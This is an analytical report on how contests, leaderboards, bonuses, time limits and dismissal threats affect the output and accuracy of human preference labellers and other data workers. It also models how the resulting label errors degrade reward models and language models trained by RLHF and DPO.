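Contributors to the call made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions that leading models could not answer. Scale AI reports that 13,000 questions went on to human experts for review and that 3,000 appeared in the first public version. The organisers settled on a final set of 2,500 in April 2025, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*. The prize money averages about $38 for each question that reached a reviewer. Some contributors may have cared more about co-authorship, and nobody ran the same call with a flat fee, so these totals can't show how many questions the prizes brought in.

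FutureHouse, a research organisation that develops AI for biology, used human and AI-assisted checks to compare the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam with published research. About 29% had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Jin and colleagues give the margin of error as 3.7 percentage points.

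One question in the audit asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a handful of atoms, each lasting less than a thousandth of a second. That answer was certainly hard for a model to give, but FutureHouse objected that chemists don't expect oganesson to behave like a noble gas, or even to be a gas.

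Selecting for difficulty can produce many such errors even if writers are mostly careful. Several leading models had to fail a question before a person reviewed it. A question with a wrong official answer nearly always passes that test, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer and all of those passed, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or 27%. The filter could therefore turn a low error rate into one close to what FutureHouse found, even without prizes.

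Prizes could still make errors more common. A writer competing for $5,000 has a reason to make a question more obscure, and can see immediately whether the models get it wrong. Checking the answer takes longer and earns the writer nothing unless a reviewer would have noticed the mistake. This is an example of the multitask problem, because difficulty is easier to measure than correctness. But errors also occur in tests whose makers offered no prizes. Jin and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, an older and easier test, contain errors, and that the rate exceeds half in several subjects.

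The reviewers worked under different incentives from the writers. Phan and colleagues told reviewers that they need not verify an answer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes, although they could spend longer if they wished. For a question at the edge of a specialist field, five minutes may be too short even to find the relevant paper.

Jin and colleagues blame the errors partly on flat pay for reviewers, which they say encouraged lazy consensus. Phan and colleagues don't state how much the reviewers were paid or on what basis, so that explanation is unproven. The five-minute instruction is enough to explain why reviewers missed difficult errors, and a bonus for the best reviewer would have done little with that instruction still in place. The reviewers resemble preference labellers more than the writers do, since both judge other people's work. But the project did not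 rank its reviewers, so its error rate is not evidence about the effects of ranking labellers.

In reply to the audit, Phan and colleagues put the rate at which experts disagreed with the official answers at 15.4% for the public questions, and at about 18% in a separate review of biology, chemistry and health. An expert who disagrees may be wrong or reading an ambiguous question differently, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the 29%. Jin and colleagues also report that only 26% of audited questions passed verification without changes. That figure seems to come from a later project, *HLE-Verified* (2026), where a question could need a change to its explanation even if its answer was right.

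The organisers have since revised the test as HLE-Rolling. Scale Labs says they have corrected this version over the past year, using internal checks and outside experts' comments, and replaced some easy questions with harder ones. They hope researchers will move to it once models approach the highest score that the original test's faulty answers allow. If 15% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores only 85%.

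Repairs on this scale are possible because the test has only 2,500 questions and outsiders can look up most of the answers. A company that finds 15% of its preference labels are careless can't look up the right answers, so it would have to pay for new judgements.

### A week-long staff contest

In spring 2023 the software company Databricks used a contest to quickly collect examples of good answers for training Dolly, a chatbot that other businesses could use freely. Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) reports that the company asked its 5,000 employees to write questions and answers, summaries and creative prose.

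*Free Dolly* (2023), Databricks' own announcement, reports that the company promised a large award to the top 20 contributors and updated a leaderboard every night. The organisers had doubted they would reach 10,000 examples, but passed 15,000 within a week. They then closed the contest because they feared it would interfere with people's normal work.

This is close to the scheme in the report's question, since salaried employees competed by rank for an extra payment. Output exceeded the organisers' expectations, but their guess is a weak baseline. Employees may also have joined in because their company had asked them to, or because chatbots were new and interesting. With 20 prizes among as many as 5,000 people, most can't have had a realistic chance of winning.

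Databricks' decision to stop is more informative. The company saw that a prize for one task could draw employees' effort away from their other work, and that the lost work might be worth more than the examples. This is less of a risk for a labelling company whose workers only label, but it would have the same problem if the people competing for a bonus were also supposed to train newcomers or report faults in the guidelines.

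The published collection has about 15,000 examples, according to the project description reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms. Databricks warns in the documentation that the text may repeat errors and biases from Wikipedia, which contributors could consult, and that some contributors were not native English speakers. Neither problem has much to do with ranking. The company published no error rate for the leading contributors or anyone else, so the contest provides evidence about speed but doesn't show what happened to quality.

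None of these examples is a preference label. Careless writing, such as a one-line summary of a long article, is much easier to spot than a careless choice between two answers.

### Volunteers on a leaderboard

Other projects ranked volunteers, who competed for recognition more than money. *RoFT* (2020) describes a website where people earned points for judging whether text came from a machine. They could climb the leaderboard only by judging more texts, which the designers wanted because they needed volume. *TeleCrowd* (2020) collected formal versions of informal sentences through the messaging service Telegram, where people could either propose a version or vote on one. It offered a final prize for finishing at the top and showed contestants how far they were from the next competitor.

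Aya, a project led by Cohere's research laboratory, was much larger. About 3,000 volunteers from 119 countries wrote and corrected roughly 204,000 prompts and answers in 65 languages between May and December 2023. *Aya Dataset* (2024) describes leaderboards that ranked people by an "Aya score", both within each language and across the whole project. A program on the volunteers' chat server posted the day's ten leading contributors, the totals for each region and the number of days left. People who reached set goals on the leaderboard received certificates and custom clothing, so the material rewards worked partly like threshold bonuses.

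The organisers reportedly changed the score during the project to reflect quality as well as the number of contributions. If so, they had probably noticed the weakness that the multitask model predicts in a ranking based on volume. The change wouldn't show how much quality had suffered or whether the new score restored it. To find out, they would need to compare work from before and after the change, allowing for volunteers' growing experience.

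The uneven spread of the work was a more visible defect. Many volunteers made only one or two contributions, and in some languages a few people supplied most of the text. A leaderboard may encourage this by giving the leaders a reason to continue when others stop. In a project meant to represent how a whole community writes, the most productive contributor's 5,000th answer is less useful than an equally good first answer from a newcomer.

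The same concern applies to preference labels, which are supposed to represent many people's judgements. Suppose 100 labellers each supply 1% of the labels. If a contest leads ten of them to do five times as much, their share rises from 10% to 36%. If those ten share a taste for long answers, the reward model will learn that taste more strongly, even though everyone labels as carefully as before. An employer could limit this by capping each person's labels or by giving the most productive people's labels less weight in training, but either would weaken the reason for holding the contest.

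OpenAssistant collected preference labels directly, unlike Dolly and Aya. In early 2023, volunteers built a public collection of chatbot conversations by writing prompts, writing replies as the assistant, and rating other people's messages. They also ranked several replies to the same prompt from best to worst, and each ranking gives a set of preference labels. The website had a leaderboard but did not pay contributors.

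Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and gave 461,292 quality ratings. The average was about 12 messages per person, but participation was very uneven. They warn that the data over-represents the values and interests of the most active contributors.

The project had volunteers check one another's messages for spam and poor writing. This worked for text, because a reader can see what is wrong with a bad reply. When volunteers ranked replies, the organisers combined several people's votes, which reduces the effect of a careless vote but doesn't identify who cast it. A volunteer who wanted points could therefore have ranked replies at random with little risk of being caught. The published totals don't show whether many did.

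The project's logs might help to answer that. Several volunteers ordered the same replies, so researchers could check whether people agreed less with others on clear comparisons while they were climbing the leaderboard. A fall in agreement would suggest that they were rushing for points, though it could also mean that they were tired. A future project could separate these two explanations by hiding the leaderboard from a randomly chosen half of its volunteers.

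## How commercial preference labellers are paid

Most commercial labellers earn an hourly rate or a fee per task, often under a time limit and sometimes with a bonus for finishing a set number of tasks. No company appears to have publicly described a cash prize for its highest-ranked preference labellers. Ranking may matter more for who keeps getting work, since continued work is worth far more than a bonus to many labellers.

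Much about how commercial labellers are paid is private. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. OpenAI published its labelling instructions for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, but such instructions cover how to judge an answer, not how an employer decides whom to keep. Developers usually buy labels from a data company, which may hire through staffing agencies, and labellers often sign non-disclosure agreements. In February 2025 a union alleged that GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff rate Google's AI products, had illegally silenced workers about pay. A team leader told Fortune (2025) that the company had introduced a policy after he circulated a union survey on pay and benefits.

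### Advertised rates and actual earnings

Pay depends heavily on expertise. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* covers 3,988 roles that were open on 4 December 2026 and stated an hourly rate. For the typical kind of work open to US residents, the best-paying platform advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. In law, medicine and finance, the best-paying platform was Surge AI, at $300 an hour, and the worst-paying was Volga Partners, at $24. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters have offered civil rights lawyers $400 an hour, and names Mercor as one of the platforms that place professionals with AI companies.

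Adverts don't show how many paid hours people get. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Respondents reported a median of $15 an hour and 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for this time. Someone who waited eight unpaid hours on top of the median 29 would earn less than $12 an hour overall. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of workers in poorer countries in which about 34% of time on the platform was unpaid.

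The American survey probably over-represents unhappy workers, because the organisers recruited through social media and worker networks. It also covers search rating, content moderation and other data work as well as preference labelling.

Pay can differ widely even within one team. GlobalLogic's "super raters", who assess and rewrite answers from Google's AI products, at first earned $28 to $32 an hour, but those hired later through agencies earned $18 to $22, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. TELUS Digital's *Content Reviewer* advertises lower "estimated hourly earnings" of $14 for rating search results. A rater writing in Fortune (2024) had earned $14 an hour for almost two years while Google's contractors hired others at $12 and $10. By then Google had dropped its minimum pay rule for contractors, saying it wanted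 to make clear that it was not the raters' joint employer.

Rates can also fall from one project to the next. Futurism's *Short Changed* reports that Mercor ended a project for Meta that had employed some 5,000 labellers at its peak and paid $21 an hour, then offered them very similar work at $16. Two workers said Mercor justified the lower rate by promising steadier work and higher limits on weekly hours.

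xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, employs "AI tutors" directly. Davis (2025), in *Elon Musk's xAI Is Reportedly Set to Hire Thousands of 'AI Tutors'*, gives a range of $35 to $65 an hour for most of these jobs. The range is $45 to $100 in the specialist listing xAI's *Applied Math Tutor*. In another listing with the same range, xAI says that pay depends on experience, skills, education and location, among other factors.

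Expertise, location and type of contract explain most of the differences in pay, such as the gap between a lawyer's $400 and a search rater's $14. Labellers cannot change these factors by labelling faster, so the gap is not a prize in Lazear and Rosen's sense.

### Targets and timers

The clearest published example of a bonus rewards workers for reaching a threshold. The data-work platform Neevo explains in *Bonus Payments* that some jobs pay extra to anyone who meets a target, such as 50 valid tasks. This gives a worker with 45 tasks and an hour left a strong reason to hurry, but gives no such reason to someone who has already finished 50. Requiring tasks to be valid protects quality only if the checker can spot careless work.

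Outlier, Scale AI's platform for hiring freelancers to rank AI answers and do similar work, may use targets too. EBIT's *Mission / Incentive*, an index of help topics, includes questions about the currency of Outlier "missions" and about tasks that don't appear on a worker's "mission dial". This suggests a payment for completing a certain number of tasks, but the headings don't give the terms, and EBIT's connection with Outlier is unclear. Outlier's own *Frequently asked questions* mentions only hourly and per-task pay, at a rate workers see before they start.

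Time limits are much better documented than bonuses. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69% of workers had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task. A rater at the contractor Telus described being allowed five minutes to check a video, with no pay for extra time. At $14 an hour, the rater would earn $1.17 for the task even if it took ten minutes, which would halve the hourly rate to $7. The rater therefore has a strong reason to finish within five minutes, but no reason to finish sooner if pay is based on the time actually spent, up to that limit.

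A former Outlier worker said that on certain projects, tasks expired after an hour and workers who hadn't submitted by then were paid nothing. Someone earning $15 an hour who was still reading after 55 minutes could submit a rough answer and collect nearly $14, or work on a better one and risk getting nothing. The same worker described tests in which people had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if they failed. Even a skilled and diligent worker could lose the whole payment, because the result depended partly on the model.

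None of these arrangements requires ranking, though some could involve it indirectly.

| Arrangement | Example | Do other labellers' results matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | xAI's tutors | No |
| Fee per task | Some Outlier projects | Only if there are too few tasks for everyone |
| Bonus for reaching a target | Neevo | No |
| Time limit on pay | Telus and Outlier, by workers' accounts | Only if the employer bases the limit on colleagues' times |
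| Removal for poor accuracy | Help page attributed to Outlier | Not if the standard is fixed |
| Cutting a set number of workers | Possible in any large layoff | Yes, if performance decides who goes |

When tasks are scarce, even an ordinary piece rate can make labellers compete with each other. Suppose 100 equally fast labellers share a queue of 10,000 tasks, so that each completes 100. If one doubles their speed, they complete about 198, taking the extra 98 from the others. If everybody doubles their speed, each completes 100 again, but the company gets its labels in half the time. As in a tournament, the employer benefits when everyone works harder, but the labellers as a group earn no more. Under hourly pay, a group that empties the queue sooner is paid for fewer hours.

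### Competing to stay on

Continued work is a prize in a rank-order tournament if places are limited and relative performance decides who gets them. Many labellers could lose a lot in such a tournament. Of the workers AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed, 31% had been suspended, 88% of them without pay. A former Outlier worker waited three months for a manager to lift a suspension and never learned the reason for it.

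Suppose a company dismisses the 20 slowest of 100 labellers at the end of a week, and each needs four weeks to find similar work. At $15 an hour for 29 hours a week, dismissal costs each of them $1,740 in lost pay. If luck varies as much as in the earlier $40 contest between two people and everyone works equally hard, one more label raises the chance of staying by about 1.4 percentage points. The increase is the same as in that contest, but it is now worth about $24 instead of $0.56. The formula would then predict hundreds of extra labels per person, more than anyone could produce by reading carefully, so labellers would have to skim or risk dismissal.

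This incentive weakens if the company chooses some of the people it dismisses at random. If it picked ten of the 20 at random and then dismissed the ten slowest of the rest, an extra label would be worth about $15. If it picked all 20 at random, the label would be worth nothing. One of the survey's interviewees described dismissals as random and said that people who had been promised a raise were among the first to go. In *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling*, Bitter (2026) reports that four people who had trained AI for Uber's clients said the job paid more per hour than similar ones, but that workers also complained of opaque dismissals. An opaque dismissal may still be based on a ranking that the company doesn't disclose.

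Large layoffs don't necessarily involve ranking people either. xAI cut at least 500 workers from its data annotation team in September 2025, saying that it needed fewer general tutors, while it recruited specialists, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. That reason explains why the general team shrank, but not how xAI chose who stayed. The company then promised annotators a 10% raise, and dismissed more people after telling annotators that the layoffs were over, according to Business Insider's *Inside xAI's tumultuous month*. Staff who expected further cuts had a reason to work harder whether or not they knew how xAI would choose whom to dismiss.

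Other employers say they remove workers for failing to meet a standard. Outlier's *Contributor Facing FAQs*, a document on a demonstration site whose link with Outlier is unconfirmed, warns of permanent removal from a project after large drops in accuracy or many bad reviews. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, customers can reject work, and accurate workers are more likely to get further jobs. Neither rule by itself means that one worker's success harms another. On its own website, Outlier also tells freelancers that turning down a project won't reduce the number of projects it offers them.

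An accuracy standard can still be impossible to meet. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas told the survey's organisers that raters had to be 97% accurate, but that their guidance didn't cover the range of answers they saw. In Liu and colleagues' model, a fully careful labeller agrees with an expert only 82% of the time, even on clear comparisons. If accuracy were measured by such agreement, nearly everyone would miss a 97% standard, and the company would have to decide on other grounds whom to keep.

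Workers may not know whether they face a standard or a ranking. Only 14% of those surveyed found the requirements for staying in good standing completely clear. One contractor on GlobalLogic's Google projects described trying to meet unrealistic times without knowing whether colleagues were faster ("Are you leading the pack?") and said that some people drove themselves to burnout. A vague standard may draw more effort than a known one, as in Ho and colleagues' typo experiment, but months of uncertainty could wear people down.

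Competition between data companies puts a different kind of pressure on raters. One worker recalled a manager telling raters to improve their times or lose their jobs, because the firm hadn't yet won the project from Google. All the raters would share the benefit of the contract, but a single rater in a large group could do little to win it, so the threat would mainly work through managers who watched individual times.

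Dismissals also change who does the labelling, which a weekly cash prize does only if the losers quit. If the employer in the first pay example dropped the labeller who finishes the fewest labels, Chloe would go, although she is the most accurate of the three. Average output would rise from 120 labels a day to 140, and the accuracy of all the labels together would fall from 78% to 74%, without Ana or Ben changing how they work. Dropping Ana, the least accurate, would instead raise accuracy to 84% and reduce average output to 100.

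Promotion, the prize that Lazear and Rosen had in mind, seems to be worth little in this work. Of the GlobalLogic raters promoted alongside one team leader, 70% received no raise, according to The Nation (2025). Their prize gap was zero, or negative if the new job was harder. Labellers also have little reason to compete for a place on a project they expect to close soon. According to a passage on data work in Longreads, any particular job exists only until machines can successfully imitate it.

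### Haste, poor guidance and chatbots

The evidence that labellers work under short deadlines is fairly strong. According to OSNews, Bloomberg obtained documents in 2023 showing limits as short as three minutes for checking some of a Google chatbot's answers, and six contract workers described growing workloads and more complex tasks. Later accounts from GlobalLogic workers mention about five minutes per task. Reading two 500-word answers at 250 words a minute takes four of those five minutes, which leaves one minute to check facts and explain the choice.

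There is less evidence about how much accuracy suffers. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than half of the workers with time limits, or over a third of all respondents, said the limits were often too short for accurate work. Workers are well placed to know when they have skipped reading part of an answer, but nobody compared their labels with labels made without time pressure. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it to someone else for lack of time. If they skipped the longest answers, the labels they submitted might be accurate, but the hardest comparisons might have gone to the people most willing to guess.

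Bad labels can also have causes other than haste. Only 13% of respondents said they were never given tasks without adequate training, and a fact-checker in Florida guessed that poor instructions caused about three-quarters of unusable work. Google's raters had previously skipped answers outside their expertise, but in late 2024 a new policy encouraged them to rate the parts they understood. That change could raise throughput and lower quality without any bonus or ranking.

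Google replied to complaints about the raters' conditions by saying that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors employed the raters and were responsible for how they worked, according to Particle News's summary of a Wired investigation. Google did not dispute the time limits in that reply. GlobalLogic had given no detailed public response.

Labellers short of time could also ask a chatbot which answer is better. The document attributed to Outlier forbids AI tools, automatic typing and unauthorised pasting from elsewhere. It also forbids leaving a task open while browsing other websites, which suggests that the company worries about people being paid for time they didn't work, as well as about rushing. A ban shows that an employer expects some people to be tempted, but not how many give in or whether ranking or time limits make the temptation stronger.

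Common measures of quality could reward chatbot use. Suppose 50 labellers compete on how often they agree with one another, and any two careful people agree 71% of the time. Ten of them secretly copy their answers from the same chatbot, which always gives the same verdict on a given pair and agrees with each careful person 71% of the time. The ten always agree among themselves, so their average agreement with their colleagues is 76%, while the other 40 labellers stay at 71%. With enough comparisons, the ten would take most of the top places. They would also finish sooner and, if the employer showed them a pair again, make the same choice as before.

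If labellers used a chatbot to choose their answers, the customer would be paying human wages for the chatbot's opinions. A bonus for reaching an agreement threshold would also reward this, but a ranking adds pressure on honest labellers, who lose their prizes as more colleagues cheat. If 25 of the 50 labellers used the chatbot, those 25 would average 85% agreement. An employer could look for groups of labellers who agree much more with each other than with everyone else, though people with similar tastes might form such a group too.

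### Why testimony can't isolate ranking

A rater who rushes may be responding to an unpaid timer, fear of dismissal, a low wage that requires a second job, or a manager's warning about a contract. Raters often face several of these pressures at once. They can describe what they felt and did, but they can't know how they would have worked under the same timer with no threat of dismissal. Raters who were happy with a ranking are also less likely to contact a union or a journalist, and those who have signed non-disclosure agreements may say nothing.

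The companies' records could separate some of these causes. A data company might tell labellers on one project that it will keep a fixed number of them, and give no such warning on a similar project with the same timer and hourly pay. Researchers could then compare how the two groups' speed and consistency changed after the announcement. To measure consistency, both groups would need to label some earlier pairs again, including close ones. Researchers would also have to track the people the company let go. Otherwise, dismissing the slowest labellers would raise a project's average speed even if nobody worked faster.

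## What more labels with more errors do to a trained model

Hurrying labellers may produce more labels but also more wrong ones. A model trained on those labels could be better or worse, depending on how many errors the hurry adds and whether different labellers make the same mistakes.

### When extra labels make up for errors

Suppose 55% of careful people prefer answer A to answer B. If a developer records a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, careful labels average 0.10. Now suppose labellers mistakenly record the opposite choice with probability p, at random and independently of one another. The average shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2p, so with 25% errors it is 0.05. Individual labels still vary as much as before, and it takes four times as many of them to measure an average half as large equally well. In general, n labels with random errors carry roughly the information of

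n(1 − 2p)²

careful ones. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, build a training method on the same shrinking of the signal.

Raising the error rate from 25% to 30% cuts a label's value from 0.25 to 0.16 of a careful label's. The customer then needs about 56% more labels to make up the difference, a larger increase than two of the three tweet-tagging contests achieved. A five-point rise requires a larger increase in labels when the error rate is already high. Going from 10% to 15% requires 31% more labels, while going from 40% to 45% requires four times as many.

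The approximation works best for close comparisons. Where 90% of careful people choose the same answer, a label with a 25% error rate is worth about 0.11 careful labels, and making up for a rise in the error rate from 25% to 30% takes 67% more labels. The formula also assumes that the developer has fresh comparisons to label and that more data would still improve the model.

In Liu and colleagues' coin-toss model, the share of items judged with care, η, equals 1 − 2p, where p is the share of labels that are wrong. A labeller who guesses on 10% of items therefore gets only 5% wrong, but their labels carry 19% less information.

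If labellers disagreed only because of random errors, we could calculate the value of their labels from how often two of them agree. Agreement of 71%, which is typical for preference labels, would mean an error rate of about 18% and a value of 0.42 per label. Labellers also disagree because their preferences differ, so the rate of random error should be lower than 18%.

Theoretical work supports the formula under simplified conditions. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) finds that the tolerable error rate approaches 50% as the dataset grows, and its bound has the same n(1 − 2p)² form apart from a logarithm. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011) finds that when employers give each item to several workers, the number of labels needed per item is proportional to 1/q, where q measures the crowd's reliability. *Achieving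 Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (2016) defines that reliability as the average of (1 − 2p)² over the workers.

When labellers are hasty, having several of them judge the same comparison is less useful than having each judge a different one. If three people with 30% error rates judge the same comparison, their majority verdict is right 78% of the time and is worth 0.32 careful labels. If each judges a different comparison, their three labels are together worth 0.48 careful labels. Repetition may still be worthwhile if it helps the employer identify careless labellers.

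Knowing each labeller's accuracy matters more after a contest that makes accuracy uneven. In the earlier hypothetical contest, which cut average accuracy from 80% to 75%, the company would need 44% more labels to make up the loss if it weighted everyone's labels equally, but only 32% more if it used each person's accuracy to give better labellers more weight.

### An eight-hour day

Labellers may lose little by hurrying at first and much more later. Suppose a labeller who spends t minutes on a comparison chooses the right answer with probability

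0.5 + 0.3(1 − e^(−t/2))

A labeller who spends no time on a label is guessing, and even with unlimited time is only 80% accurate. The table shows the output of one eight-hour day.

| Minutes per comparison | Labels | Accuracy | Worth in perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60 | 79% | 20.8 |
| 4 | 120 | 76% | 32.3 |
| 2 | 240 | 69% | 34.5 |
| 1 | 480 | 62% | 26.8 |
| ½ | 960 | 57% | 16.9 |

The best pace is about two and a half minutes per label. A labeller who normally takes four minutes could speed up to about a minute and a half before a day's work became less valuable than at the normal pace, even though accuracy would fall throughout. At one minute per label, the company would have four times as many labels but 17% less information than at four.

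Rushing is less attractive if the customer pays per label. If labellers spent two minutes on each label instead of four, the customer would pay for twice as many labels and get only 7% more information. A prize for the most labels would still favour a labeller who takes one minute per label over one who takes two.

The curve is invented, and the best pace depends on its shape. An employer could estimate the real curve by giving similar labellers different time limits on comparisons that already have trusted labels. Long responses would probably need a different curve from short ones. The calculation applies only if hurried mistakes are random.

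### Errors that labellers share

Haste can also push labellers' mistakes in the same direction. A labeller who has no time to check facts may trust the more confident answer, and one who skims may judge by length. Lambert warns that models can inherit such biases from their labellers, including prefix bias, where the beginning of an answer has too much influence. Labellers who read only the beginning might introduce this bias.

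*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) traces how a shared bias could pass through training. The paper offers a hypothesis about distressed raters, not measurements, but its arithmetic applies equally to haste. Suppose two answers are equally good but one is longer, and labellers rush 20% of their judgements. If they choose the longer answer 65% of the time when rushing and 50% of the time otherwise, 53% of all labels favour it, so the reward model scores it higher by ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.

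Later training can magnify this small advantage. In the standard formula, the advantage multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If λ is 0.1, a model that was equally likely to write either answer would write the longer one 77% of the time after training.

More labels don't remove this bias. With 1,000 labels, the 53% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the bias might be mistaken for chance. With 100,000 labels, the standard error is 0.16 points, and the reward model learns the bias more precisely.

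Some errors are shared within one office or project but not across the whole workforce, and these average out slowly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between raters in the same group. Together, these raters' labels are as informative as those of about 48 independent people. By the same formula, doubling every group to 400 would raise that number only to 49, so the company would do better to hire people in new groups.

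Labellers who copy the expected majority create a different distortion by exaggerating how many people prefer the popular answer. Suppose 60% of careful people prefer answer A, but 95% of labellers report A. The reward model then learns a gap between the two answers' scores about seven times as large as it should be, while agreement between labellers rises from 52% to 90%.

In a simulation by Luo and colleagues, the same share of wrong labels did much more damage when the errors followed a shared pattern than when they were random. The researchers knew the true preferences and reversed 10% to 40% of labels, either at random or according to a feature unrelated to quality. With ordinary training, the error in the direction of the learned preferences averaged 0.383 when the reversals were random and 0.591 when they followed the feature, compared with about 0.15 when all labels were correct.

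### Models trained on spoiled labels

Researchers usually test the effect of bad labels by reversing some labels in an existing dataset. Luo and colleagues did this with 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on these comparisons by direct preference optimisation (DPO). A separate reward model then judged its answers against those of a model trained on the original labels. Its win rate against that model fell from 50% with no labels reversed to 45.9% with 10% reversed, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%.

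Label errors can also harm a language model through the reward model used to train it. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trained one reward model on ordinary labels and another on the same labels with 30% reversed at random, then used each to train a language model. The first language model had a win rate of 74.3% and the second 48.7%. The second also began to produce worse answers late in training. Another reward model scored the answers in this experiment too, so neither result directly shows what people would have preferred.

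Random guesses do less harm than the same number of reversals, because half of them are right by luck. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested this on reward models built from Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing half of the training labels with random ones lowered average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, from 84.3% to 75.7%. Replacing all of them lowered it to 53.2%. The half-random dataset kept nearly three-quarters of the original's improvement over random labels, although by the formula it held only a quarter of the information. If the original dataset was larger than the model needed, it could lose much of its information with little loss of accuracy.

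A developer who checks only a reward model's accuracy may not notice the damage from wrong labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed up to half of the 160,800 training labels in Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset and trained reward models of two sizes. For the smaller model, reversing 10% of labels lowered accuracy on held-out comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points, and accuracy was still above 61% with 30% reversed. The average gap between the rewards for preferred and rejected answers fell faster, halving when about 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger.

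The shrinking gap is weaker evidence of hidden damage than Wu takes it to be. Random errors bring the recorded choices closer to 50–50, so even a perfectly fitted reward model would show smaller gaps. A model that halved every gap would still rank the same answer first. The labels also had problems before Wu changed any, since 50 online participants agreed with them only 56.1% of the time.

Wu's test of how well the reward models choose answers is more useful. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model chose the answer it scored highest. The reward model trained on the original labels then scored these choices. As the share of reversed labels rose, choosing from many answers helped less. With half the labels reversed, the choices were no better than random, even though the model trained on those labels gave its choices higher scores as the number of answers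 grew. That model also tended to score longer answers higher, so even random errors can leave a model relying on length.

Earlier studies differed on how much label noise is tolerable. Liu and colleagues reproduce results from Gao and co-authors (2024), in which the final model's performance fell as more labels were wrong, in both summarising and dialogue. Wu cites another 2024 study in which reward models seemed robust until 30% to 40% of labels were wrong. The two findings are compatible, because a reward model can rank most ordinary pairs correctly and yet make mistakes that later training exploits.

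Errors may do more harm when a task has checkable answers. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that wrong answer keys reduced performance in mathematics at every noise level tested. Answer keys are not preference labels, but the result is a concern for companies that also use labellers to write or check answer keys.

These training experiments show how much errors harm a model, but they don't test whether faster labelling makes up for the harm. Researchers could train one model on 10,000 labels with 25% random errors and another on 15,600 with 30%. If the information formula holds, the two should perform about equally well. Repeating the test with labels from hurried people would show how much real errors differ from random ones.

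### Filtering and correcting labels

If a developer knows the rate of random errors, it can correct for them on average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for one such method, robust DPO:

corrected loss = [(1 − p) × loss for the recorded choice − p × loss for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2p)

With 25% errors, this formula counts the loss for the recorded choice one and a half times and subtracts half the loss for the opposite choice. It removes the bias that random errors cause, but it can't recover the lost information. As the error rate p approaches 50%, the formula divides by a number close to zero, which greatly magnifies small fluctuations in the data.

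Luo and colleagues compared this correction with their own method, RW-DPO, which gives less weight to labels that strongly conflict with the partly trained model's predictions. They also tested PLC-DPO, which sorts labels by how strongly they agree with the model's predictions. The table gives win rates against ordinary DPO on the original labels.

| Training method | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
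|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Robust DPO, given the true error rate | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The last two methods seem to make errors harmless, but probably not by finding them. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11% to 13% of the others. PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly over right and wrong labels and did just as well. Both also beat ordinary DPO when nobody had reversed any labels. Much of the improvement may come from training less aggressively on every label. If so, these methods would be of little use for identifying careless labellers.

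No filter can reliably recognise a wrong label on a close comparison from that label alone. Luo and colleagues prove this for an ideal detector that is given the true preferences and a 50% prior probability that the label was reversed. Even this detector would be wrong 40% of the time when careful people split 60–40, and 10% when they split 90–10.

Filters can also mistake honest disagreement for error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automatic tool flagged between 1.4% and 47.8% of the labels in each of five public datasets as bad. If all the flagged labels in the worst dataset were random reversals, its 355,456 labels would be worth only about 700 careful ones. It is more likely that the tool flagged many reasonable choices on close comparisons.

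The same paper proposes SelectiveRM, a filter that ignores labels conflicting with those on similar answers. After the researchers added errors to a safety dataset, the filter raised the share of variation explained by the reward model from 64% to 77%. It had a smaller effect on a language model trained with the reward model, raising one safety score from 0.727 to 0.745. The researchers acknowledge that the filter may fail when errors look like a consistent pattern. For example, if most labellers favour long answers, the filter could keep their labels and discard those of the few who read carefully.

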